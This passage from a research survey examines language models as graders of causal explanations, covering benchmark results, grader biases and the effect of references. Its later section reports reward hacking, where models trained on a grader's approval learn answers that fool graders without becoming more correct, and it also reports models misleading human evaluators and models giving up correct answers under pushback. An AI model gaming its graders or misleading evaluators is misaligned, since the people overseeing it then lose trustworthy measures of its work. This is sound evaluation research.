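The prompt doesn't indicate the right answer, so the grader needs outside information about other metals to reject the claim about heat storage. If the grader makes the same mistake as the explanation, it will probably accept the explanation.

Published graders vary in how much guidance they get. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric with five parts: whether the explanation describes the data correctly, gets the numbers right, answers the question, is consistent, and avoids unsupported claims. The model considers all five but returns a single score of 0, 1 or 2. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) gives no rubric and asks for a yes or no on whether one statement causally explains another.

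The same grader can also give the same text different scores on different runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their scores varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. Averaging several runs reduces the random variation. But Feng, Zhang and Chen point out in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) that averaging doesn't remove errors the grader makes every time, such as a preference for long answers.

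### Is grading easier than explaining?

The main argument for model graders is that checking an explanation should be easier than coming up with one. A programmer may have to search thousands of lines to find out why a test failed, but can check a colleague's suggestion by looking at one line. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument and connects it to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

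Graders may also have an advantage because they only have to recognise the right explanation, not recall it. People usually find it easier to recognise a name in a list than to recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models. A model that failed to produce heat conduction as the explanation of Tom's burn might therefore still recognise it as the right one.

The comparison with P versus NP is limited because it assumes an exact check. A short program can check whether a completed Sudoku is correct. No such program exists for explanations of a bankruptcy, so the grader can only estimate their quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that choosing outputs with an approximate grader raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is correct.

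Grading can even be harder than writing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that writing gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because the writer needs only one of them. A model asked why Tom's fingers burnt can give the textbook answer, but a grader has to judge whatever answer it receives, including borderline ones. The paper's mathematical example is a pair of networks with different structures. Such a pair is easy to draw, say one network with three links and one with four, but it can be hard to tell whether two large networks have the same structure.

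The same paper shows that picking the right answer from a list is easier than judging one answer on its own. Someone who can judge single answers can find the right one by checking each answer in the list, but it's possible to pick the best of three without knowing whether it is any good. So a grader's success at ranking explanations doesn't show that it can grade a single one.

### Six models on TSQueryBench

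Sivalingam and colleagues tested the same models on both writing and grading explanations. They generated 500 artificial series of 100 to 500 numbers, each with a question such as whether there is an anomaly and how large it is. A program then wrote a correct, a partly correct and an incorrect explanation of each series.

In one series, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35. The correct explanation gives the increase as about 451.5%, and the partly correct one gives it as 470.4%. The incorrect one suggests there is no significant anomaly and mentions a deviation around step 40. Checking the percentage takes one subtraction and one division, but writing the explanation also requires finding the jump.

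Each model wrote its own explanations, which one human annotator marked. It then picked the best of the three ready-made explanations (ranking) and scored each of them separately as 0, 1 or 2 (single scoring). Guessing would get 33% on both grading tasks. Writing has no such floor, since a model is very unlikely to produce the right step and the right percentage by luck. To allow for this, the last column of the table rescales single scoring so that guessing gets 0% and a perfect grader gets 100%:

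corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3).

| Model | Writing | Ranking | Single scoring | Single scoring, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% | 58% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% | 3% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% | −7% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models grade explanations reliably when given a rubric, and much better than they write them. That fits the results for Qwen-3 8B and Gemma-4 31B, but DeepSeek-V3.2's corrected score for grading is only slightly higher than its score for writing. Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA-3.1 8B did better than guessing when they ranked explanations, but not when they scored them one at a time. On four of the ten question types, Haiku got 33% when scoring one at a time, which is what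 a grader would get by giving every explanation the same score.

The writing scores may also understate what the models can do. All six models nearly always failed to describe changes in variability. In the paper's example, Qwen-3 8B reported a fall in variability but placed it at step 34 instead of around step 45. It also compared the highest and lowest values before and after the fall instead of giving standard deviations. This omission counted against the answer, although the question required only a comparison of the variability. The ready-made explanations always included the expected figures, so part of the gap between writing and grading may arise because the models weren't told which figures the annotator wanted.

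The grading scores may be too high because a grader could reject many of the incorrect explanations on style alone. The program wrote them in wordy, hedged language and often stated that nothing had happened. Hiding the series from the grader would be a simple way to measure how much this raises the scores.

These explanations also describe what happened in the data, not what caused it. A grader that can check a percentage against a list of numbers may not be able to tell whether a sales campaign caused a jump in those numbers.

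### Telling an explanation from a related fact

CLEAR-3K is closer to causal explanation. Liu and colleagues collected 3,008 school questions, each with an assertion and a possible reason for it. In one, the assertion is that the cerebellum controls movement and posture, and the reason is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

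They tested 21 open models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. To summarise the results, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect grader and around 0 for one that guesses. Let TP be the number of valid explanations that the grader accepts, FN the valid ones it rejects, TN the invalid ones it rejects and FP the invalid ones it accepts. Then

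MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TP + FP) × (TN + FN)).

When both statements were true, Qwen3-14B accepted 938 of 1,175 valid explanations and 169 of 715 invalid ones. Its MCC was therefore

(938 × 546 − 169 × 237) / √(1,175 × 715 × 1,107 × 783) ≈ 0.55.

Several models reached an MCC of 0.55, and none scored higher. The MCC is useful here because a grader that accepted everything would be right on 62% of these items but would score zero.

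The table shows how often some of the models accepted each kind of item. The MCC covers only the items where both statements are true.

| Model | Valid explanations | True but not an explanation | At least one false statement | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 12% | 13% | 7% | −0.01 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 70% | 32% | 23% | 0.38 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 85% | 36% | 15% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39% | 17% | 18% | 0.23 |
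| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 34% | 13% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 24% | 6% | 0.55 |
| Gemma3-27B | 93% | 64% | 33% | 0.37 |

Most of these models were much better at rejecting false statements than at rejecting true ones that explained nothing. In Tom's case, they would probably reject the false claim about heat storage more readily than the true one about electricity.

A model's size isn't the only thing that affects how strictly it grades explanations. Liu and colleagues found that small models reject too much and large ones accept too much, which describes the LLaMA and Qwen2.5 models well. But Qwen3 became stricter between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, with its false-positive rate on true statements falling from 35% to 24%, and even the smallest Gemma3 model accepted 64% of the true statements that explained nothing.

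They also argue that models mistake similar wording for causation. The invalid reasons that Qwen3-14B accepted had an average similarity of 0.580 to their assertions, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected. The difference is less than half a standard deviation, and it is only a correlation. Reasons on nearly the same subject as the assertion may be harder to judge. A better test would be to reword an item without changing its meaning and check whether the verdict changes.

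A permissive grader can also hide differences between the models it grades. Suppose 85% of one model's explanations are valid and 70% of another's. A grader with Gemma3-27B's error rates would accept about 89% and 84%, so the two models would look almost equally good. A grader with Qwen3-14B's error rates would accept about 72% and 63%, which would still understate the difference and would make both models look worse than they are.

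About a quarter of the CLEAR-3K questions are mathematical, and a rule about angles can explain an answer without causing anything. The 21 models are also far behind the best models of December 2026, so 0.55 isn't a ceiling for model graders in general.

### Finding a faulty or missing step

Many explanations have several steps, and a grader may need to identify which one is wrong. Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this in *C²-Faith* on 450 mathematical solutions where people had marked every step correct. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

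In one test, the grader saw a single step along with everything before it and decided whether it followed. In a harder one, it saw the whole solution and had to name the faulty step or say that there was none. Each grader also saw the original solutions, to measure how often it found fault with correct work:

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered steps accepted | 17.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
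| Single step: correct steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: altered solutions accepted | 10.7% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Whole solution: correct solutions rejected | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: faulty step correctly named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

A grader's false-positive rate here is the share of altered steps and solutions it accepts. Mittal and Arike use the term for the opposite error, rejecting correct work.

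DeepSeek-V3.1 caught more of the altered steps than the other graders, but it also rejected nearly three in ten correct steps. When grading whole solutions, all three graders reported errors in a large share of the correct ones. Suppose 10 of 100 solutions contain an error. At its measured rates, o4-mini would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 36 of the 90 correct ones, so about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

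Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the graders could catch more than 98% of altered steps, because the graders tended to miss different ones. But if one grader's warning were enough to reject a step, the combination would reject at least as many correct steps as DeepSeek-V3.1 does alone.

In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted steps from solutions and asked the graders to rate the completeness of what remained from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the middle steps missing, the graders gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. With access to the original solution and the deleted steps, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2. That figure is also a model's judgment, but the difference suggests that graders overlook gaps when the remaining text reads smoothly. A grader could make the same mistake with "The fire heated the block", which reads well without the conduction step.

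Mittal and Arike call the first kind of test "causal", but they mean that each step follows logically from the earlier ones. The results therefore don't show whether a grader can recognise a false mechanism. Causal explanations in ordinary prose may well be harder to check. The altered steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, perhaps because symbols are easier to compare with earlier steps.

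### What a reference adds

Several studies find that graders give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports this from experiments in three languages. *No Free Labels* (2025) found that graders without references agreed with experts mainly on questions the graders could answer themselves, and that expert-written references largely fixed the problem. The limitation is serious because people most need a grader for questions that models get wrong.

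A physics study shows how much a reference can help recent models. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. The table shows the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available:

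| Grader | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |

Every model graded more accurately when given the correct solution. Averaging the five models' marks gave an error of 12.7% without the solution and 8.3% with it. Most of the improvement seems to come from better marking of flawed answers. On answers that deserved full marks, 57% of the total, the error stayed at about 8%, so on the rest it must have fallen from about 19% to 8%. This fits the finding that graders without references are too generous, although some of the errors on flawed answers could have been marks that were too low.

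A reference can help a model grade answers to questions that it can't answer itself. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it accurately once they saw the reference.

To grade an explanation of a particular event, a model may need evidence more than a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that read three passages and answered that they didn't give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A grader that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the grader also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range. Similarly, a grader can't check an explanation of why a server crashed without seeing the server's logs.

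Showing the source to three graders raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good and bad items, from 57–59% to 78–80%. The most expensive grader cost at least 10 times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it. Kumar and colleagues also found that the most relevant part of the source, about a tenth of it, was nearly as useful for checking the claims as the whole source.

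### Wrong and incomplete references

In Yeadon and colleagues' study, every model grading physics answers had an error roughly two to three and a half times as large with a false solution as with no solution. The false solutions contained changes such as a flipped sign or a doubled number, and the models gave many correct answers almost no marks because they disagreed with these solutions. This happened partly because the models were told to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly, even though they were also told to give credit for other methods that were clearly correct. If a reference explanation fails, as about one in ten did in e-CARE, a grader with similar instructions could reject better explanations for disagreeing with it.

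Incomplete references cause a similar problem, and they are probably more common. When Feng and colleagues had a model compare 624 short factual answers with lists of accepted answers, it wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted only 5. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the same tendency for legal questions with official answers. The grader accepted about 3% of the answers that people judged incorrect but rejected 15% of those they judged correct, sometimes because the answer was less specific than the official one.

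Whether a reference helps depends on how many good answers a question has. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many texts are acceptable, a reference summary alone did not help. The original article reduced false complaints, but adding a reference summary to it undid most of that reduction. Explanations can be of either kind. "Why did Tom's fingers burn?" has one main answer that can be worded in many ways, while the collapse of a bank can have several good explanations that share few ideas.

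One solution is to accept an answer that matches a reference but not to reject one just because it doesn't. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that does roughly this:

1. Search Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer can't influence what the search finds.
2. If the answer matches a reference, accept it.
3. Otherwise, compare the answer with the evidence from the search.
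4. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, fall back on the grader's own knowledge.

A serious factual error lowers the score even if the answer matches a reference. On new questions, FactForm's average error across correct and incorrect answers was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best grader that used references alone. FactForm gave more credit than that grader to correct answers, but also somewhat more to wrong ones. It cost about a third of a cent per answer, roughly four times as much as a simpler grader. Feng and colleagues tested it only on short factual answers. A grader could use Wikipedia to confirm that copper conducts heat well, but is less likely to find out there whether a missing delivery delayed a particular building.

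### Grading against a causal graph

A reference can also be a causal graph, which shows the objects and events involved, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people with scientific training draw one for each of 3,062 questions about images and videos. The graph for Tom's burn might have arrows from the fire to the hot block, from the hot block to the hot fingers, and from the hot fingers to the burn.

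The grader then answers narrow yes/no questions, such as whether the explanation mentions the block and whether it says that the fire heated the block. These questions are easier than deciding whether the whole explanation is correct, and the answers show what is missing. The explanation "The fire heated the block" would get credit for one arrow out of three.

GPT-5.4 agreed well with a trained annotator when both graded the same 320 items in this way (Cohen's kappa 0.82). Agreement was slightly higher on whether the explanation included the right things (0.86) and lower on whether it described them correctly (0.76). This check used only one annotator and didn't cover GPT-4o, the older grader used for the paper's main results. GPT-5.4 also agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (kappa 0.84), but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.95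 in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of economics exams in which two graders with the worked solution judged whether answers were correct.

The main results show why it helps to grade the links separately. Explanations by GPT-4o mentioned 68% of the objects, properties and events in the graphs but only 28% of the causal links between them. The other ten models showed the same pattern. Some of the missing links may have been too obvious to mention, but a grader that checked only for the right topics would have rated these explanations much too highly.

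These scores measure only how much of the graph an explanation covers. An explanation could include every link and then add that copper burns people because it conducts electricity, without lowering its score. A grader would need a separate question about false or irrelevant additions, and the graph is less help in answering it.

The graphs also take skilled work. Tang and colleagues needed ten annotators, each handling about 300 questions, and a second person checked each item. But once a graph exists, it can be used to grade explanations from any number of models.

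## What biases do model graders have, and can models exploit them?

Model graders often favour answers that are wordy, look well sourced or appear in a particular position, and a model trained on a grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's errors. Averaging can't remove systematic errors like these. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a problem of validity, because the grade partly measures the wrong thing, and treats random variation between runs as a problem of reliability.

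### Length

The usual test for length bias is to give a grader two answers with the same content, one wordier than the other. In Tom's case, the wordier one might be "Copper, as physicists have long recognised, is a good thermal conductor." Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave such pairs to GPT-4o-mini in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, and it chose the more elaborate answer every time. But it marked down obvious padding, so it seems to reward the appearance of substance, not length alone.

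Stronger graders usually have less of this bias. Among the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, the bias was large in cheap models such as Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero in GPT-5.1. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax.

### Order of presentation

To measure order effects, researchers show a grader the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two verdicts conflicted. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat's on 14%. When one model had written all the answers, the figures rose to 25% and 44%.

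Some of these conflicts are only random variation between runs. Xu and colleagues estimated position preference separately from this variation. Their figures imply that, given two equally good answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the one shown first about 80% of the time and DeepSeek-chat about 8%. Sonnet still found all the best answers in their test, where it saw every pair in both orders, so showing both orders is an easy and effective remedy for this bias.

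### The grader's own style

It is hard to tell whether a grader favours its own writing, because a good model's work may deserve the high ratings it gives itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated their own and each other's selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections most, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections highly. After an adjustment for quality, the models showed no significant self-preference on average, though they varied considerably.

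*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests a stricter test for self-preference, using questions the grader itself got wrong. Suppose a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a better one 30% of the time, and prefers another model's similarly wrong answer 25% of the time. Only the 5-point difference is evidence of self-preference, and the rest is ordinary bad grading. Any real preference may also be for a familiar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a response's style and the data used in the grader's later training both affect how much the grader favours its own responses.

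Other features of style can have large effects on graders' verdicts. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and similar decoration to one of two otherwise equivalent answers. The right verdict was always a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

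A grader can score one explanation higher than another but prefer the lower-scored one when it compares them directly. It can also give both the same score and still prefer one. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found one of these conflicts in 23% of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B was the grader.

They blame coarse scales for much of this. Suppose a grader assigns one explanation a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and another a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 3. If it reports only the likelier score, both explanations get a 4, although their probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Using such averages on a 100-point scale cut the conflicts to 15%.

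A grader's scores contradict its comparisons more often when the answers are closely matched. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons on 78% of the easier pairs and 42% of the harder ones. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. For example, one that scored and compared explanations purely by length would never contradict itself, but it would ignore whether the explanations were correct.

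### Do a grader's reasons explain its verdict?

Graders can give reasons for their verdicts, and Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant labels affected both. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, compared pairs of summaries from a collection of 1,000. In most tests, a language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The texts stayed the same under five conditions:

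- Blind: the summaries had no labels.
- True: one label named a language model as the source, and the other named an older kind of summarising program.
- Flipped: the two labels changed places.
- Placebo: the labels looked credible but carried no information.
- Reveal: the grader gave a verdict under flipped labels, then saw the labels corrected and gave another.

When the prompt asked for a direct verdict, the graders changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. These figures probably overstate how much the graders trusted the labels, because some models change their answers whenever someone questions them, and none of the five conditions asked a grader to reconsider without changing the labels. Trust in the labels alone also wouldn't explain why the verdicts moved towards the favoured summary under the "true" labels but hardly at all under the flipped ones.

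The graders' stated reasons changed even when their verdicts didn't. Tapwal and colleagues put the average change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to interpret because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula. Their results for style are easier to interpret. When they padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts moved towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding. Calling the longer summary more detailed would count as a match.

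Asking the graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made the padding more effective, shifting verdicts by 9 to 14 points. When the graders instead wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, padding moved verdicts by at most 2 points and corrected labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. Part of this improvement came from declaring more ties, which was right for these summaries but could hide real differences elsewhere. The graders were small, the only task was summarising, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer models or to causal explanations.

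A grader's explanation of its grade can probably be plausible without being faithful, because it is a model's explanation of its own output. Suppose a grader calls "Heat passes quickly through the metal to his hand" too vague, but actually rejected it because a label named a small model as the author. Reading the grader's reasons wouldn't reveal this, but regrading the answer without the label might.

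The reasons a grader gives can still offer clues to its biases. When the graders in Zhao and colleagues' study chose the decorated answer, nearly all their explanations mentioned its sources or citations. But the explanations presented these as merits, so a reader might easily have agreed.

### Scepticism and giving in

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) examines two biases that matter particularly for causal claims. One is skepticism, where a model rejects too many valid claims. Given 50 valid causal claims, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60%, GPT-5.2 rejected 10% and GPT-4-Turbo rejected none.

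Other models judge correctly but then give in. Chang asked models whether claims about the effects of interventions were sound, then challenged every answer with a message along the lines of "I suspect you are wrong, rethink":

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 12.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
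| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 75.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 75.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 20.7% | 87.2% |

GPT-3.5 improved because it corrected all of its initial mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also corrected all of its mistakes, but it had made few, and it abandoned three quarters of its correct answers. A vague expression of doubt did more harm than a user arguing for the flawed claim, because most models resisted the argument.

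GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of invalid counterfactual claims, compared with 75% for GPT-4-Turbo. Chang reports that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, but this is hard to reconcile with another table in the paper, where 59.5% of its answers are classed as correct and only 15% as excessive hedging.

Chang's remedy, the Recursive Causal Audit, checks an answer against the model's own reasoning. The auditor is another model that doesn't know the right answer. It passes an answer only if:

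1. The response contains everything the prompt asked for, such as the key variables and assumptions.
2. No part of the reasoning contradicts another part.
3. The verdict follows from the reasoning.
4. The verdict doesn't rest solely on the user's opinion.

For example, a model might reason that the severity of patients' illness confounds a comparison of two treatments, but still call the causal claim valid. The auditor would reject this answer and send back its criticism. On later attempts, the prompt also tells the model to be sceptical, ignore the user's hints and give more detailed reasoning. Chang reports better results on counterfactual claims with the audit, but doesn't separate the effects of the sceptical prompt, the extra detail and the feedback.

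Like the logic check in IBE-Eval, the audit passes reasoning that is consistent but wrong.

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) measured how much a similar audit helps on 1,000 causal cases. The audit detected 77% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model, but about half of the detected errors remained after the model tried again. Accuracy rose by about 10 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not clearly change for the other three models. The criticism also made the models abandon 21% to 32% of their correct answers. In 51 cases, every model stayed wrong throughout, even though its reasoning was well structured.

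### When removing a bias does harm

The obvious remedy for length bias is to estimate how much a grader rewards length and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't supply this estimate. In their model, the chance that a grader prefers explanation a, shown first, to explanation b depends on

(q_a − q_b) + c × (L_a − L_b) + k,

where q is quality, L is length, c is the length bias and k is the preference for whichever explanation comes first. Suppose that one explanation is one unit longer than another and has a two-point advantage after allowing for order. It could be two points better, with no length bias, or one point better, with a bias of one. Both accounts predict exactly the same verdicts.

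In 48 sets of real verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. Researchers can estimate k, however, by swapping two explanations, which changes their order without changing their quality.

Correcting a grader's scores for length requires an assumption, usually that longer answers are no better on average. LLMBar, a test of graders, includes pairs where the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these pairs, people preferred the longer answer only 13% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini preferred it 40% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, people did tend to rate longer summaries higher, and with the correction the grader found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

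The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because Xu and colleagues used people's verdicts to fit the correction on LLMBar but relied on the assumption on SummEval. Still, the results show why a correction that works on one collection can't simply be applied to another. Causal explanations may often be closer to SummEval. For example, "The fire heated the block" is short because it leaves out a step, so correcting for length could reward the omission.

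One solution is to write each explanation in a short and a long version with the same content. The two versions are then equal in quality, so a consistent preference for either length must be bias. Another is to test the correction on a few trusted comparisons and use it only if agreement with them doesn't fall. With 10 or more such comparisons, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting, but even with 40 comparisons, it approved only 59% of the useful ones.

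Telling a grader to ignore a feature can also make it overlook flaws in reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with citations, the graders stopped rewarding them but also stopped penalising missing steps. The test used 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer had citations but left out or weakened a step in the reasoning, and the other was complete. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under a prompt that told graders to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

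A two-stage method brought the rate back to 97% or more for the commercial graders. The grader first rewrote each answer as a record of its claims and gaps, leaving out the citations, and then compared the records. The method cost five to six times as much as a single grading call.

### Why a panel shares its members' errors

If three graders each accept 20% of invalid explanations, a majority vote accepts about 10% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all accept the same ones. Voting therefore doesn't remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long explanations.

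Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels fall short of independence. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences for whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this to an equivalent number of independent votes:

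9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

The result was similar on a task closer to causal explanation, where the models chose which of two hypotheses better accounted for some observations. The panel was right 88.7% of the time and the best single model 91.2%. This comparison somewhat favors the single model, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify it, and a different model was best on each task. A panel may still be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which grader to trust, but agreement among its nine models is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent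 graders would be.

### Selecting and training on a grader's score

A grader's biases do more damage when developers use its scores to select explanations. If a developer generates 100 explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, it may be the best explanation or the one that best exploits the grader's mistakes. Training a model on the grader's scores repeats this kind of selection many times.

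Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems to write answers that it would itself accept when judging without a reference answer. The required answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou's error rates imply that about 28% of accepted answers were correct before training and 21% afterwards, so by the end an accepted answer was barely more likely to be correct than an average one.

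The new mistakes also fooled graders that had played no part in the training:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the grader's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the grader became no more lenient. This is good evidence that training on the grader's verdicts caused the problem. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so models that are usually right have less room to exploit a grader. When the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points.

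When the grader had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, its acceptance rate for wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. Just telling it to recalculate had not worked. This method suits mathematics, where a program can check whether two answers match. With causal explanations, the grader would have to judge for itself whether the two answers agree, and both could contain the same mistake.

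Better graders may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models severely exploited the graders they were trained on when those graders didn't reason before scoring. When the graders did reason first, scores from a separate, larger model, gpt-oss-120b, also rose during training. But most of that rise came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 training steps, and the models may have found a style that both graders overrate.

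A model doesn't need training to exploit a grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote another model's prompt to raise a grader's score for its explanations. The optimiser found that the grader gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so it made the model begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. Scores rose, although the passage added nothing. The grader's developers had also overfitted its prompt to the 15 examples they used to adjust it. The grader agreed with human labels on 80% of those examples but only 52% of the full set of 54.

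None of these experiments had people rate causal explanations before and after a model trained on a grader's score, so the size of the effect on such explanations is unknown. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people evaluating them, so models can exploit human ratings too. Anyone who uses a grader's score to select explanations or train a model should measure the grader's error rate again on the new explanations, because the old rate may no longer apply.

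## Can causal claims be checked against each other?

We can check causal claims about the same system against each other, because true claims must be consistent. If the claims conflict, at least one of them or one of the test's assumptions is wrong. This check doesn't require human graders or an answer key. But false claims can also be consistent, so passing the test proves little. The methods are new, and researchers have tried them on only a few sets of claims from language models.

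### Contradictions as evidence

The simplest contradictions involve relations such as time order. If a model answers that A came before B, B before C, and C before A, the answers form a loop, and at least one of them is wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) looks for such contradictions in answers about time, space and family relations. In its simplest form, the paper's inconsistency score is the share of answers we would have to remove to get rid of every loop.

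Causal claims have to fit together. If education raises income and income improves health, education should normally improve health too. IBE-Eval's consistency check tests only whether the steps of one explanation lead to its effect, but here we compare separate claims with each other, and often with data.

Numerical claims also have to be consistent with each other. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch et al., 2025) tested whether causal quantities combined correctly along a path when Llama, Phi and GPT models worked on a math word problem. All the models except o1 made more errors on more complex paths. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) checks, without an answer key, whether a model can carry out an intervention and predict the counterfactual outcome. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially on this check, so ordinary accuracy scores can hide differences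 in causal reasoning.

### Comparing causal graphs

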